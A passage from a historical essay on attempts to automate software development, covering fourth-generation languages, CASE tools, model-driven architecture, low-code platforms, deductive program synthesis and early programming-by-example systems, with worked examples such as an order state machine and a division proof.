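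Tech Monitor also cited a survey by the software company Ready Systems, in which maintenance could take 67 percent of a project's cost, testing 15 percent, requirements and design 11 percent, and coding 7 percent. If these figures are roughly right for business software, writing the code ten times faster would save only about 6 percent of the total. A 4GL could save more if its programs were also easier to maintain, as Singel said IDEAL's were.

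The market for fourth-generation languages survived nonetheless. Tech Monitor put sales of databases and their languages at about $3 billion for 1990 and ended by asking whether COBOL's days were numbered after all. By then, Martin had moved on to tools that generated programs from diagrams.

SQL outlasted most of the products in Butler and Bloor's report, and report writers, which turn a description of a layout into a finished report, became a standard part of business software. Programmers themselves now write much of the world's SQL, inside larger programs. D. Richard Hipp, who created the SQLite database, recalled that companies once paid COBOL programmers to write the code that a short SQL query now replaces (quoted in Willison, 2026). Programmers didn't go away, Hipp said: "It just meant the job changed a little bit." He admitted to simplifying slightly, and COBOL programmers also did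 plenty of work besides queries.

Spreadsheets came closest to development without programmers. Schussel's *A Perspective on the Application of Fourth Generation Languages* counted them among the 4GLs, and they fit the definition. A payroll clerk can enter a formula for hours times rate plus bonus in one cell and copy it down for 100 workers without writing a loop, and the spreadsheet works out which cells to recalculate when a number changes. Decades later, *98% of Developers can’t program a computer* (2026) gave spreadsheets as an example of applications that no longer seem like programming. The clerk has written a small program, but it probably took no work from programmers, because it would never have reached the top of the data-processing department's waiting list.

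## Generating programs from diagrams

After fourth-generation languages, James Martin took up computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools. An analyst drew a model of the system instead of typing a description of the result, and the tool checked the model for gaps and contradictions and generated code from it. The idea came back around 2001 as model-driven architecture and again in the 2010s as low-code platforms, with different notation each time but much the same mechanism.

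### What a CASE tool did

Analysts mostly drew two kinds of diagram. A data-flow diagram of a mail-order firm has a circle for each activity, such as "check order" or "bill customer", and arrows for the information that passes between them. An entity-relationship diagram has a box for each kind of thing the firm keeps records about, and lines for the connections between them. For example, one customer can place many orders, and one order can contain many items.

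The tool kept the content of these diagrams in a shared database, the repository, so it could check them against each other. If an analyst drew an arrow carrying the customer's address into "bill customer", the tool could look for an entity that held an address and warn the analyst if there was none.

The code generator came last. It could produce database tables from the entity boxes. It could also turn a sketch of a screen into the COBOL that displayed the screen and saved what a clerk typed. But a circle marked "check order" did not contain the rules for checking an order, so somebody had to write them, usually in a restricted language much like a programming language.

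INPUT (1988) included all these parts in its picture of a complete CASE system, but few products had them. According to the British consultancy Butler Cox (1988), people mostly used "CASE" for tools that covered only analysis and design. Code generators could by then use the output of such tools, but a set of tools that fully supported an application's whole life cycle was still several years away.

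### Promises and sales

Jones (1991) reported in *The Benefits of CASE* that suppliers promised anything from a tenfold rise in productivity to error-free applications, and then tested these claims. INPUT's *Towards the Fifth Generation* (1988) forecast that the West European market for development software and related services would grow from $1,965 million in 1987 to $7,900 million in 1993. Sales of front-end tools, which are used for analysis and design, had just risen 75 percent in a year.

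Butler Cox (1990) predicted that by the mid-1990s the various tools would be more powerful and better integrated, and would raise both productivity and quality. The same report noted that such promises had rarely come true, citing COBOL, FORTRAN and 4GLs. Butler Cox's clients worried that CASE would also fall short. Many people in the industry bought the tools even though they knew this record.

### IBM's AD/Cycle

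In September 1989 IBM announced AD/Cycle, a framework built around a single repository on the customer's mainframe, which tools from different companies would share. A firm might plan its data with one company's product, draw its designs with another's and generate COBOL with IBM's own. Just before the announcement, Tech Monitor passed on a report that AD/Cycle would "support and automate the building of applications across the entire development cycle", though not all at once.

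More than 30 firms said they planned tools for IBM's AD/Cycle, according to Tech Monitor (1989). The repository was due in mid-1990, for a one-time charge of between $94,000 and $243,000 depending on the size of the mainframe. IBM's tool for modelling a whole business was due around the end of that year. Tech Monitor's *IBM shows the picture on the lid of its AD/Cycle, Repository box* described the repository as little more than a straightforward database, and as passive because it held information for developers but could not run applications.

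Two companies' tools can share a design only if they use the same definitions of terms like "entity" and "process" and record them in the same way. IBM had not published these definitions when the consultant Ken Orr spoke at a conference in early 1990. Orr complained that IBM had shown the framework, but "they haven't told us how it's actually going to work" (quoted in Computing Canada (1990)).

The plan failed within a few years. IBM issued a statement that moved AD/Cycle towards small groups working on local networks and did not mention the mainframe repository, which Tech Monitor understood IBM had abandoned. IBM said customers wanted to develop software in a decentralised way, on a mixture of machines. A later note on George Schussel's site, attached to an article in Datamation (1990), gives a similar reason: systems that split the work between desktop computers and servers were cheaper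 and more practical. The partner programme lasted longer, but few customers had taken it up after almost four years, according to Lynch's *IBM firm up SystemView and AD/Cycle Strategies*.

This was partly bad timing, because IBM had designed AD/Cycle around mainframes just as its customers were moving away from them. In Application Development Trends' *XML, Integration, and more* (2001), the IBM manager John Swainson recalled that ten years earlier most discussions had been about how repositories "were going to save the world".

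### What the buyers got

Jones had unusually good data for the period, from a database Butler Cox kept of its clients' projects. He compared 320 projects that reported using CASE tools with 507 that did not. He measured output in function points, which count what a program does for its users, such as the screens and reports it provides, so using more code to do the same thing does not raise the count.

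| Projects | Function points per person-month, compared with no CASE |
|---|---|
| All 320 using CASE tools | Nearly 10 percent fewer |
| 8 using analysts' design tools without a 4GL | About 25 percent fewer |
| 30 using code generators | At least 55 percent more |

The CASE projects as a whole had about 10 percent fewer errors in testing and in the first month of use. Those with code generators had about 35 percent fewer errors per function point, though only 14 of them had error data.

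Eight projects is a very small sample, the tools were not assigned at random, and the CASE projects were about a third larger than the others and under more time pressure. Still, it makes sense that the gain came where a machine translated something, and that tools that only helped people draw seem to have added work. Jones estimated that design took nearly 25 percent more effort on the CASE projects. Some of that effort may have produced systems that suited the business better, but Jones could not measure this.

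The tools also had to earn back their price. Jones cited an American estimate that they would cost almost $6.5 million over five years for a department of 200 developers, or about $6,500 per developer per year. At the estimate's rate of $200 a day for a developer's time, that equals about 32 working days, roughly a seventh of the year. A gain of 55 percent would easily cover this, but drawing tools that slowed the work down would have to save a lot of maintenance later to pay for themselves.

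A few companies reported much better results. Yorkshire Water, a British utility, believed it was delivering three times the function in half the planned time and called this a sixfold improvement, though that figure depends on how accurate the plan was. But 70 percent of the clients Jones surveyed got less from CASE than they had expected. Although 88 percent used it somewhere, it supported only 27 percent of their development work.

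Kemerer (1992), in *How the Learning Curve Affects CASE Tool Adoption*, cited a study which found that one year after their introduction, 70 percent of CASE tools and techniques were never used, 25 percent were used by only one group, and 5 percent were widely used but not to capacity. Kemerer's explanation was that the first projects with a new tool usually go worse than projects with the old one, so managers who expect an immediate benefit give up too early.

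Kemerer quoted one forecast that productivity would fall by half for six months, return to normal for the next six, and then run 30 to 50 percent above the old level. A team would lose three months of work at the start and need six to ten months of higher productivity to make it up, so it would break even 18 to 22 months after buying the tool. In other forecasts, just getting back to the old level took from about six months to more than two years, and Kemerer found no published data to choose between them. The explanation is plausible, but without such data a vendor could use it to excuse almost any disappointing result.

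Part of the difficulty had little to do with learning the software. *Radical and Incremental Innovations in Systems Development* (Orlikowski, 1991) compared two companies under invented names, based on 120 interviews at one, 40 at the other, and observation of developers at work. SoftCo, a firm of 13,000 consultants, built its own tools around an existing fourteen-volume method that every employee had learned. Its developers adapted without much trouble, but the tools raised expectations of what was feasible, so the systems they built tended to be larger and more complex than they would otherwise have been.

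ChemCo, a chemical and petroleum company, had no standard method and bought CASE tools to help impose one. It wanted a single set of shared data to replace what one employee called "as many customer databases as Kellogs has cornflakes". The information systems division reorganised itself, but the business units resisted. They had always paid for their own systems and owned the data in them, and managers had benefited from keeping that data to themselves. A tool can store a shared definition of "customer", but departments have to agree on it first, which is a political problem.

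Orlikowski's *CASE Tools as Organizational Change* (1993), a study of two organisations' experiences, again distinguished between incremental and radical change. Juhani Iivari's *Why Are CASE Tools Not Used?* (1996), based on a survey in Finland, also pointed to management, finding that developers used the tools less when they felt free not to. That fits ChemCo and SoftCo, which both made their tools compulsory on new or large projects, but compulsory use is weak evidence that developers found a tool helpful.

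By then the mood had changed. The subtitle of INPUT's *CASE* (1993) was "Down or Downsized?"

### One model, many platforms

In 2001 the Object Management Group, an industry consortium, adopted model-driven architecture, which used the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard set of diagrams for software. The new promise was that a company could keep its model when its databases, languages and operating systems changed. A person would draw a platform-independent model, and tools would apply transformation rules to turn it into a platform-specific model and then into code. For the mail-order firm, with a relational database as the platform, the steps might look like this.

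| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Platform-independent model | An Order has a date and a total, and contains one or more Items. |
| Transformation rules | Make a table for each kind of thing. Where one thing contains many others, give each of the others a column for the number of the thing it belongs to. |
| Platform-specific model | A table ORDERS with columns ORDER_ID, ORDER_DATE and TOTAL. A table ITEMS that also has a column ORDER_ID. |
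| Code | The SQL commands that create the two tables. |

If the firm switches to another kind of database, a specialist writes new rules once and regenerates everything. Writing the rules is the skilled part of the work, and it is worth the effort when a firm can apply the same rules hundreds of times.

This works well for structure, but the model above doesn't define what happens when a customer cancels. Much of an ordinary program consists of such behaviour, and with plain UML, programmers usually added that behaviour to the generated code by hand.

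### An order as a state machine

Executable UML, which Stephen Mellor and Marc Balcer set out in a 2002 book, was meant to add the system's behaviour to the model. Each kind of object gets a state machine, a diagram of the conditions it can be in and the events that move it from one to another. An action language describes what the system does at each move. A tool can then run and test the model before anyone chooses a platform, and a "model compiler" can translate all of it into code.

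Suppose an order can be awaiting payment, paid, shipped or cancelled, and three events can change its status. The analyst draws four arrows, shown here as a table.

| State | Payment arrives | Customer cancels | Warehouse ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awaiting payment | Paid | Cancelled | |
| Paid | | Cancelled | Shipped |
| Shipped | | | |
| Cancelled | | | |

A manager can see from the diagram that the warehouse should not ship an unpaid order. The generator can turn the diagram into a program that looks up the next state from the current state and the event. A tool can also detect that eight of the twelve combinations of state and event are blank.

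A program generator can't fill in the cases that a diagram leaves out. A payment may arrive for a cancelled order because the customer cancelled while the bank transfer was still in progress, and then the firm owes a refund. A customer who cancels after shipping is asking to return the goods. A second shipment of the same order may be impossible, or may mean that somebody pressed a button twice. The analyst has to find out what the firm wants in each case.

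Then someone asks how to handle partial payments, which Schwab (2025), in *Why We've Tried to Replace Developers Every Decade Since 1969*, lists among the questions hiding in a simple-sounding order system. The diagram could have an extra state called "part paid", but it can't have one for every possible amount. The order needs a running total and a comparison, and the firm also wants to reserve the stock once the customer has paid in full. In an invented action language, the modeller attaches this to the arrival of a payment:

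    PAID_SO_FAR = PAID_SO_FAR + AMOUNT
    if PAID_SO_FAR >= TOTAL
        for each ITEM in this order
            reserve ITEM.QUANTITY of ITEM.PRODUCT
        move to Paid
    else
        stay in Awaiting payment

This is program text, with a variable, a condition and a loop, and it has a bug. If the first item is in stock and the second is not, the order moves to Paid with only the first item reserved. Fixing the bug takes more text to test whether each reservation worked, release the earlier ones if it didn't, and tell the customer. Schwab also asks what happens if the email service is down, whether to retry, and how many times. The answers also have to be written in the action language, and they leave the diagram's four arrows unchanged.

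The model still leaves out much that a conventional program might include, such as how to store the items and whether the stock records are on the same computer. The model compiler handles these details. Executable UML is best understood as a high-level language with some of its syntax drawn as diagrams, and its users have to think like programmers. The Object Management Group later standardised an action language called Alf, which looks rather like Java.

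### Two copies of the truth

Most companies generated only part of a program from a model and wrote the rest by hand, rather than going as far as executable UML. This left them with a model and code that were supposed to agree.

Suppose a generated program takes ten seconds to find an order. A programmer edits the code to speed up the search and adds a rule that orders under $5 need no approval. Later, an analyst adds a delivery date to the diagram and regenerates the code. If the tool overwrites the file, both of the programmer's changes are lost. If the team stops regenerating instead, the program still works, but the diagram no longer matches it and soon nobody trusts the diagram.

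Toolmakers tried to get around this by marking regions of code that the generator would not overwrite, or by updating the diagram from the edited code. The second method works for a new column or class. It can't add the approval rule to the diagram unless the notation can express such rules, and a diagram that showed everything in the code would be as detailed as the code.

Schwab, a software consultant, names this divergence as one of the main reasons CASE projects struggled, along with slow programs and generated code that needed substantial manual work. Turkovic, a developer writing in January 2026 who remembers the CASE period, describes the same trouble keeping models and code in sync under model-driven architecture. Both accounts are recollections without supporting figures, but they agree with each other and with how the tools worked. Turkovic adds that getting the specification right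 was at least as hard as writing the code. Fred Brooks made a similar argument in 1986, when CASE was new.

A compiler avoids the problem because programmers normally change the source and recompile instead of editing the output. For a diagram to serve as the source, it has to contain everything the program needs, and the generated code has to be fast enough that programmers aren't tempted to edit it.

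### Where diagrams lasted

Control software often meets both conditions. Engineers already think of a cruise control as a diagram in which one block subtracts the measured speed from the chosen speed, another multiplies the difference by a constant, and the result goes to the throttle. Each block has an exact mathematical meaning, so the diagram can be the complete program. Engineers can also test it on a simulated car before a real one exists. Carmakers commonly generate controller code from models in Simulink, and Airbus used a similar tool, SCADE, for flight-control software on the A380.

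Turkovic similarly concluded that model-driven architecture had some success in specialised domains where people understood well how to turn models into code and the code needed little customising.

*The State of Practice in Model-Driven Engineering* (2014), by Jon Whittle, John Hutchinson and Mark Rouncefield, looked at industrial practice more systematically, using a survey of 450 practitioners and in-depth interviews with 22 more. The sample consisted of people who worked with models, so it probably under-represents companies that tried the approach and gave up. The researchers concluded that model-driven engineering might be more widespread than people commonly believed, but that even these users rarely generated whole systems from models and instead used the approach for key parts.

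Some of the old products survived too. Martin's former company had sold a CASE tool called IEF, which British Gas and American Express were reconsidering in 1991. According to Bloor Research's *A case for CASE*, it was still on the market decades later, renamed several times and by then called CA Gen.

### Low-code

Clay Richardson and John Rymer, analysts at the research firm Forrester, popularised the term "low-code" in 2014 for products that let people build applications quickly with little hand-written code. Some of these products were older than the term. Users typically lay out forms by dragging components, define the data in tables, and draw the steps of a process such as approving an expense claim. Bloor Research suggests thinking of OutSystems and Mendix, two of the best-known products, as "smaller, more agile CASE tools".

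Unlike the CASE tools of 1990, low-code platforms usually run the applications they help build. Users normally have no reason to edit the underlying code, so no separately edited version can fall out of step with the original. According to Turkovic, low-code tools speed up simple applications, internal tools and routine workflow automation, but users "hit walls" when their requirements outgrow the platform. The most sophisticated users are often former developers.

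In November 2021 the research firm Gartner predicted that 70 percent of new applications developed by organisations would use low-code or no-code technologies by 2025, up from less than 25 percent in 2020. Unlike most promises about CASE, the forecast gave a number and a date, but the word "use" is vague. A large payment system that a bank's programmers write in Java could count if it includes one approval form from a low-code product. On that reading, the forecast may well have come true without much change in who builds software. If it meant applications built mainly on such platforms, it was a far bolder claim.

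Schwab's retrospective of December 2025 and Turkovic's of January 2026 don't establish the percentage. Schwab and Turkovic both describe low-code as useful for a limited range of work and think that demand for professional developers kept growing alongside it. Gartner had not predicted that this demand would stop growing, and the idea that business users would make programmers unnecessary came from the marketing.

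AI has since weakened one of the main reasons to buy a low-code platform. People who could not write code used to need the visual components, but now they can describe an application to a language model and get ordinary code, which has no built-in limit on what it can express. Vendors have responded by adding this ability to their products. In November 2025 Microsoft previewed a version of Power Apps, its low-code product, that generates a plan, the data tables and the application from a plain-language description.

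The platforms still offer hosting, logins, access control and connections to a company's other systems, all of which a business user who gets code from a language model still needs. The diagram may also remain useful because people who don't program can check it. A manager who can't read Java can look at the four arrows of the order process and notice that it has no step for returning the goods.

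## Deriving programs from logic and from stored programming knowledge

CASE tools and low-code platforms generate code around a method a person has already worked out. From the early 1960s, AI researchers tried to have the machine find the method as well.

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, built an early system of this kind called the Heuristic Compiler. It compared the state of the computer's memory with the state the user wanted, and looked for instructions that would remove the differences. Suppose the payroll clerk wants PAY to hold the hours times the rate. The instruction that changes PAY is STORE PAY, which copies the number the processor is working on. That number must already be the product, so MULT RATE must come before STORE PAY. MULT RATE needs the hours, so LOAD HOURS must come before that. Read from last to first, these instructions form the program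 LOAD HOURS, MULT RATE, STORE PAY.

Simon (1962), in *Artificial intelligence and self-organizing systems*, presented experiments with the compiler at a national computing conference. He also forecast that the occupation of programmer would die out. According to Barstow's *A Perspective on Automatic Programming*, Simon saw that the efficiency of the generated code was an issue but deliberately ignored it. Research on automatic programming then largely neglected the issue for over a decade. This was a serious omission, since FORTRAN had won over its sceptics by producing efficient code.

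In 1969 Cordell Green, and separately Richard Waldinger and Richard Lee, used theorem provers to produce programs. A theorem prover is a program that searches for a logical proof of a statement. An early proposal from SRI, *Research on Automatic Program-Synthesis Systems*, called it "inevitable" that computers would eventually take over the design of algorithms too, but gave no date. It also described the existing systems as "unimpressive" compared with a human programmer, and attributed this partly to weak theorem provers.

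### A proof that contains a program

The best-developed version of this idea is deductive synthesis, which *A Deductive Approach To Program Synthesis* (Manna and Waldinger, 1980) treated as a theorem-proving task. The user's specification becomes a claim that for every input that meets one condition, there is an output that meets another. If the proof shows how to compute the output, the system can extract a program from it.

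Division with a remainder makes a good small example. A mail-order firm has A items and boxes that hold B items each. It wants to know how many boxes it can fill, Q, and how many items will be left over, R. The computer can add, subtract, multiply and compare, but it has no instruction for division. The claim to prove is:

    For all whole numbers A >= 0 and B > 0
    there are whole numbers Q and R such that
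    A = Q * B + R   and   0 <= R < B

The prover starts from this goal and applies known facts about numbers.

1. Zero times B is zero, so A = 0 * B + A. Choosing Q = 0 and R = A therefore satisfies the equation. The goal also requires R to be smaller than B, so this answer is correct only if A < B.
2. The remaining case is A >= B. Another known fact is that (P + 1) * B = P * B + B. If the prover looks for a Q of the form P + 1, the equation becomes A = P * B + B + R. Subtracting B from both sides gives A - B = P * B + R.
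3. This is the original goal again, with A - B in place of A. Mathematical induction lets the prover assume that the claim already holds for smaller values of A. A - B is smaller than A because B is greater than zero, and it isn't negative because A is at least B. Suitable values of P and R therefore exist, and Q = P + 1 completes the proof.

The program follows the proof closely:

    DIVIDE(A, B)
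        if A < B
            return 0 and A
        else
            let P and R be the results of DIVIDE(A - B, B)
            return P + 1 and R

The two cases of the proof became the two branches of the program. The assumption about smaller values became recursion, in which a program calls itself. With 17 items and boxes of 5, DIVIDE calls itself with 12 items, then 7, then 2. Two items don't fill a box, so the innermost call returns 0 boxes and 2 items left over. Each of the other three calls adds a box, so the result is 3 boxes with 2 items left over.

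The proof guarantees that the program stops, because A shrinks with every call, and that the answer is correct for every permitted input. Testing could never cover all of these inputs. A proof by contradiction can show that Q and R exist without giving any way to find them, so Manna and Waldinger (1992), in *Fundamentals Of Deductive Program Synthesis*, required the proof to indicate a method of computing the output.

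DEDALUS, a running system, used similar techniques by the time of Manna and Waldinger's *Synthesis* (1979). It had over one hundred rules, many of them facts about numbers, lists and sets. One rule introduced conditions such as "if A < B", and another introduced recursive calls.

The division program is correct but slow. Dividing a billion by 3 takes it 333,333,333 subtractions, whereas long division takes about ten steps. Both methods meet the specification. As Rich and Waters pointed out, nothing in theorem proving favours the proof that leads to the faster program.

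### Why longer proofs were out of reach

The division proof looks easy because it shows only the useful steps. At each point, the prover could have applied many other facts, such as adding zero to both sides or swapping the two factors in a product. Suppose it has either ten or five possible moves at every step and can try a million sequences per second. The table shows how long it would take to try every sequence.

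| Steps in the proof | Ten moves per step | Five moves per step |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| 16 | 317 years | 42 hours |
| 32 | 3 million million million years | 740 million years |

If there are ten possible moves at each step of a proof, a computer a thousand times faster could handle proofs only three steps longer. Better guidance about which moves to try helps much more, but it too becomes insufficient as proofs grow. These figures illustrate how the search grows and don't measure any actual system, since a good theorem prover recognises repeated situations and drops hopeless lines early.

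Dividing the problem would greatly reduce the time needed. In the ten-move case, two separate eight-step proofs take 200 seconds in total, compared with 317 years for one sixteen-step proof. But someone has to decide where to divide the program and write a specification for each part, which is much of what a software designer does.

In 1992 Rich and Waters judged that no deductive method could yet prove the theorems needed for programs of realistic size. Deductive systems typically prompted the user for advice on how to continue. Rich and Waters doubted that people who wanted to avoid programming would be any more willing to help prove theorems.

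### Rules for writing code

An experienced programmer usually writes a program by remembering how to do something similar, rather than working it out from the laws of arithmetic. In the 1970s Green led a project called PSI that tried to give a machine this kind of knowledge. David Barstow built its coding component, PECOS, which turned abstract algorithms into working code. Barstow reported in 1979 that PECOS had about four hundred rules.

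Suppose the mail-order firm wants to know which customers both placed an order and returned something in March. The abstract algorithm is to find the customers who belong to both sets. Rules can be used to turn each set into a list, then to select a way of storing the list, and so on until nothing abstract is left. With 1,000 customers on each list, comparing every customer on one with every customer on the other takes up to a million comparisons. Marking the record of everyone who ordered, then going through the returns and keeping the marked customers, takes only 1,000 marks and 1,000 checks. PECOS's rules covered this method, so the program didn't have to discover it.

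PECOS could usually produce several programs for the same algorithm, which raised the question Simon had left aside of how to choose an efficient one. Elaine Kant worked on this within PSI. The choice depends on facts such as how large the sets usually are. With only three customers on each list, for example, the marks are hardly worth using. According to *Research on Knowledge Based Programming* (1979), a successor project, CHI, was meant to turn a description in a very high-level language, or possibly English or examples, into an efficient program for interpreting signals.

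A system that uses rules still has to search, because it must decide which rule to apply and where. Rich and Waters showed this with a program that reads numbers in base eight, where 124 means 1 × 64 + 2 × 8 + 4, or 84. A straightforward program calculates each power of eight separately. A faster one uses Horner's rule, which works from left to right. It starts with 1, multiplies by 8 and adds 2 to get 10, then multiplies by 8 and adds 4 to get 84.

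Turning a high-level version of this one statement into the fast loop took at least eleven rule applications. If the system had first simplified the calculation of the powers of eight, a seemingly sensible improvement, Horner's rule would no longer have matched the program. Some rules undo others, so a system can also keep returning to the same program. By 1992, systems that took the user's advice on which rules to apply were still used only in laboratories, but compilers were using more restricted sets of rules.

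### The Programmer's Apprentice

Charles Rich, Howard Shrobe and Richard Waters at MIT gave up on full automation and proposed an assistant for programmers. In *Understanding LISP Programs* (1974), Rich and Shrobe planned a prototype that would answer questions about simple programs and detect bugs in them. It would relate the code, its comments and the programmer's intentions to a library of programming techniques.

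The researchers called the standard fragments in this library clichés. Each cliché has a fixed skeleton, roles to fill, and constraints on what can fill them. For example, many programs go through a list, pick out the items that pass a test, and add up a number attached to each. The list, the test and the number are the roles. Adding up March sales and adding up the pay of part-time workers both use this cliché, with different things in the roles. A programmer could ask for a cliché by name, and the apprentice could use the same name to explain what it had done.

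Two programmers may write the same cliché in code that looks different, so the MIT group represented programs by how control and data flow between their parts instead of by their text. Shrobe, Katz and Davis (2015), in *Towards a Programmer's Apprentice (Again)*, considered this side of the project a success. It had shown that routine software is often made of standard clichés and that a machine can recognise them in existing code.

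The project did not deliver a practical assistant, and Shrobe and his two co-authors called the original idea "at least as wildly optimistic as it was visionary". Rich and Waters acknowledged that clichés cover only the routine parts of a program, because they come from past experience. For the rest, the apprentice would have to fall back on deduction and rules, with all their problems.

The 2015 paper described a new prototype that took spoken instructions and drawings. In one session, the user drew an arrow from a camera-like sensor to a disk drive. The apprentice responded that the sensor produced arrays of pixels but the disk accepted only sequences of bytes. The user told it to insert a converter. It asked whether to go through the image by rows or columns, then wrote the code. It also asked for the reason and recorded it, because one aim was to help whoever had to change the program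 years later.

This is a reasonable conversation between colleagues, but someone had already given the apprentice definitions of arrays, pixels and disk buffers. Shrobe and colleagues thought machine learning might fill part of such a library from the vast amount of code online. Language models have since learned from online code on a far larger scale, though without a separate library of clichés.

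### Lessons from oil wells

In the early 1980s, Barstow's group at the oil-services company Schlumberger studied software that interprets measurements from oil wells. Engineers lower instruments into a well and record properties such as the electrical resistance of the rock. The software then estimates what the rock contains, including how much of its pore space holds water and how much may hold oil or gas.

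The programs were between 50 and 200 pages of FORTRAN. In a typical program, about a quarter of the code for calculations dealt with the central formulas, and the rest handled special situations, such as a result that would require more water than the pores could hold. Most research on automatic programming had focused on designing algorithms, but Barstow found that this was not the hard part of writing these programs.

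The group also worked through by hand how a machine might write such a program. In one case, the analyst wants to know how much clay, silt, quartz and water the rock contains. There are seven equations and seven unknowns, so a mathematical system could solve the equations and turn the solution directly into code. But analysts know that two of the equations, those for natural radiation and electrical resistance, are only rough approximations, so they analyse the solid part of the rock separately, using more reliable measurements.

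This leaves four equations for five unknowns. Analysts also know that silt is essentially ground-up quartz and affects the remaining instruments as quartz does. They treat the two as one material, solve the four equations, and separate silt from quartz later. A program derived from all seven equations would have met its specification, but an experienced analyst would have trusted it less.

Barstow concluded in 1984 that knowledge of the application was "at least as important" as deduction and knowledge of programming. Manna and Waldinger had already written in *Knowledge and Reasoning In Program Synthesis* (1975) that a synthesis system would need a good deal of knowledge about a program's subject matter. Barstow's examples showed that this meant much more than facts about numbers and lists.

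The group's own system, phi-naught, never came into widespread use, even though it covered a narrow field. Analysts often spent hours or days writing small programs to test a new set of equations, and phi-naught was supposed to do this in seconds or minutes. Analysts could enter a problem in their usual notation, with menus and icons. The system wasn't widely adopted mainly because it accepted only equations, while analysts also wanted to specify the order of steps or what to do if some condition held.

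Barstow proposed a broader successor, but its design was still untested in 1984. Barstow thought the central question was how knowledge of the application and knowledge of programming should work together, and nobody had yet addressed it in any substantial way.

### The Air Force's software assistant

Green, Luckham and colleagues (1983) had much larger ambitions for the same ideas. *Report on a Knowledge-Based Software Assistant* proposed a system for the US Air Force that would help with every stage of software projects, including programs of more than a million instructions. Programs of that size took over a hundred programmers several years to write and were then maintained for at least a decade.

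The main idea was that people would maintain the specification instead of the code, and the assistant would derive the program again. This might have solved the problem that CASE users had when a tool regenerated its code and wiped out a programmer's changes. A new approval rule would go into the specification, and a faster search for orders would be a recorded step in the derivation. After the next change to the specification, the assistant would replay the recorded steps, adjusting them slightly where necessary.

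Replaying the steps is difficult because a recorded step may depend on something that has changed. If the faster search relies on orders being sorted by number, and the new specification sorts them by date, the step no longer works and the assistant or a person has to find a replacement.

The plan could take more than a decade and had three stages. In the short term, separate teams would build the parts of the assistant and a framework to hold them. In the medium term, they would combine the parts into prototypes, which the report called "the watershed test" of the idea. In the long term, engineers would turn at least one prototype into a production system.

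In *An Assessment of KBSA and a Look Towards the Future*, Chase and Reubenstein (1992) reviewed the program for the Air Force after nine years, when it had just finished its first stage.

| Part | What the first stage produced |
|---|---|
| Requirements | A prototype that detected contradictions between requirements, but no support for testing them |
| Specifications | An expressive language, GIST, that a computer could only partly run, with tools for editing, simulating and paraphrasing specifications |
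| Writing the program | KIDS, a prototype that met its goals for one class of algorithms |
| Project management | A prototype for estimating costs, scheduling tasks and tracking progress |
| Testing and documentation | No prototypes |
| Common framework | A prototype that had little influence on the other parts |

Chase and Reubenstein thought the program had followed its three-stage plan fairly closely, but the stage it had completed required the least integration, and its parts had been built with different languages and databases. The plan had called for each part to begin as a solid database of project information and gain reasoning abilities later, but most teams started with the reasoning. Chase and Reubenstein considered this natural, since nobody knew beforehand what information the reasoning would need to store. As a result, the assistant still needed a much more robust database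 before it could hold the information from a large project.

In *The Knowledge-Based Software Assistant*, Carozzoni called the approach a radical departure from existing practice, in contrast to CASE. CASE tools had far less ambitious goals, but companies could buy them.

### Systems that worked in narrow fields

KIDS, which Douglas Smith developed at the Kestrel Institute in California, was the strongest part of the Air Force program. It handled combinatorial problems, which require finding a good choice among a huge number of combinations. The user first wrote a theory of the application, defining the kinds of objects involved and the laws they obey, and specified the problem in those terms. The user then chose an algorithm design from a menu. KIDS adapted the design to the problem, using its theorem prover where necessary, and the user then applied optimisations.

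Suppose a planner has to assign ten cargoes to five ships. There are 5 to the power of 10, or 9,765,625, possible assignments. If the first cargo would arrive late on one of the ships, ruling out that choice at the start removes 1,953,125 assignments, a fifth of the total. One of the designs on the menu, "global search", builds a solution piece by piece and drops unpromising branches like this one. The general design doesn't include anything about ships or deadlines, so KIDS has to derive the specific tests from the planner's theory.

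Smith's group later used this approach to produce schedulers for military transport. The group reported that they handled plans with thousands of movements of people and cargo, and ran much faster than existing schedulers. This answered the old complaint about efficiency, because the knowledge stored in the system made the program fast. It also took a lot of expert work to write the theory, choose the design and guide the optimisation, and Smith described KIDS as "semiautomatic" in his 1990 paper.

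Amphion, from NASA's Ames Research Center, came closer to the original hope for deductive synthesis. It wrote programs for planetary scientists to calculate where spacecraft, planets and moons are at a given time. NASA had a large library of FORTRAN subroutines for such calculations, but a scientist had to know which ones to call and in what order. With Amphion, the scientist drew a diagram of the problem, and a theorem prover assembled the program.

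One of the problems in Stickel, Waldinger and colleagues' *Deductive Composition of Astronomical Software from Subroutine Libraries* (1994) was to find the shadow of the moon Io on Jupiter. The program needs the positions of the Sun, Io and Jupiter to calculate where a line from the Sun through Io meets Jupiter's surface. The positions can't all be for the same moment, because light takes time to travel between the three bodies. Each subroutine in the library had a logical description of what it calculated, so a proof that the shadow's position exists also gave a sequence of calls that would find it.

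This worked largely because each step of the proof could bring in a whole subroutine. Experts had already written and tested the difficult numerical code, so the prover only had to connect a modest number of subroutines. The resulting programs were short and consisted mostly of subroutine calls. To use Amphion in another field, someone would have needed a suitable library and a logical description of everything in it.

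Some of this research also led to commercial products. REFINE, the very high-level language on which KIDS ran, was on sale by 1992. Kant later built SciFinance, which generates programs for pricing financial derivatives from a mathematical description. Derivatives pricing is a good market for program synthesis because the mathematics is exact, the programs have to be fast, and banks keep inventing contracts that need slightly different code.

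Rich and Waters offered an explanation for why the successes were so narrow. The "cocktail party" system they described would communicate in the user's language, work in any field and need no human help, but every approach they knew of sacrificed one of these features. KIDS needed human help, and Amphion worked in one field at a time. A system with all three features would need expert knowledge of every application, and in 1992 they saw "no hint" that artificial intelligence was anywhere near that.

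## Programming by example and other narrow successes

Most people find it hard to write the logical specifications that deductive systems needed, but almost anyone can give an example. In programming by example, the user supplies sample inputs with the outputs they should produce, and the system looks for a program that fits them. Rich and Waters found this appealing because people who don't program already use examples to explain things to each other, and a list of examples is easy to read and change.

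### Early systems

Most of the early work produced programs in Lisp, a language built around lists. *Inferring LISP Programs from Examples* (Shaw et al., 1975) described a system that could infer some recursive programs from a single input and its output. *A Methodology for LISP Program Construction from Examples* (Summers, 1977) gave the field a theoretical foundation with a system called THESYS.

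Suppose a user wants a program that repeats every item in a list, and gives three examples.

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| (empty) | (empty) |
| A | A A |
| A B | A A B B |

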